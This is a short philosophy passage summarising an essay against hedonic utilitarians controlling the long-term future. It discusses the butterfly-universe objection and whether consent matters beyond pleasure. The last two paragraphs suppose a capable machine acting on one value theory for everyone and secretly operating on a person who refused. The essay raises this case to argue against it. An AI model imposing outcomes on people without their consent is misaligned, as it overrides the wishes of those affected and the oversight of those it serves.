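*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* calls this position conceivable but absurd. Its example is a universe filled with copies of one moment in which an excitable butterfly sips nectar from a marigold. If that were the most efficient source of pleasure, a hedonist would have to prefer it to any number of happy human lives.

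A hedonist might reply that the butterfly universe would contain little pleasure, because pleasure probably requires a mind much like ours, with memories and plans. The essay compares this hedonist to someone who thinks that only national income matters and defends this by saying that income always goes up with welfare. If that person would stop caring about income once it no longer rose with welfare, then they really cared about welfare. Similarly, a hedonist who relies on pleasure occurring only in lives like ours seems to care about the lives.

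The hedonist could instead say that pleasure is good only when it is part of a life. The essay accepts that this avoids the butterflies, but the the restriction makes it harder to maintain that pleasure is the only good thing, since something about lives must explain it. It could also imply that some animals' pleasure doesn't matter.

None of this refutes a hedonist who accepts the butterflies, because the objection relies on a judgement that such a person doesn't share. It is hard to see what further evidence could settle the matter. But most people do share that judgement, which is a strong reason not to let a machine act on the hedonist's view on everyone's behalf.

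A hedonist can support offering volunteers an operation that produces bliss and still oppose forcing it on people, because officials make mistakes, force causes fear, and people often know best what they enjoy. A capable enough machine might remove all three problems. A hedonist who would still object to a safe, painless and secret operation on someone who had refused it must think that consent matters for some reason other than pleasure.
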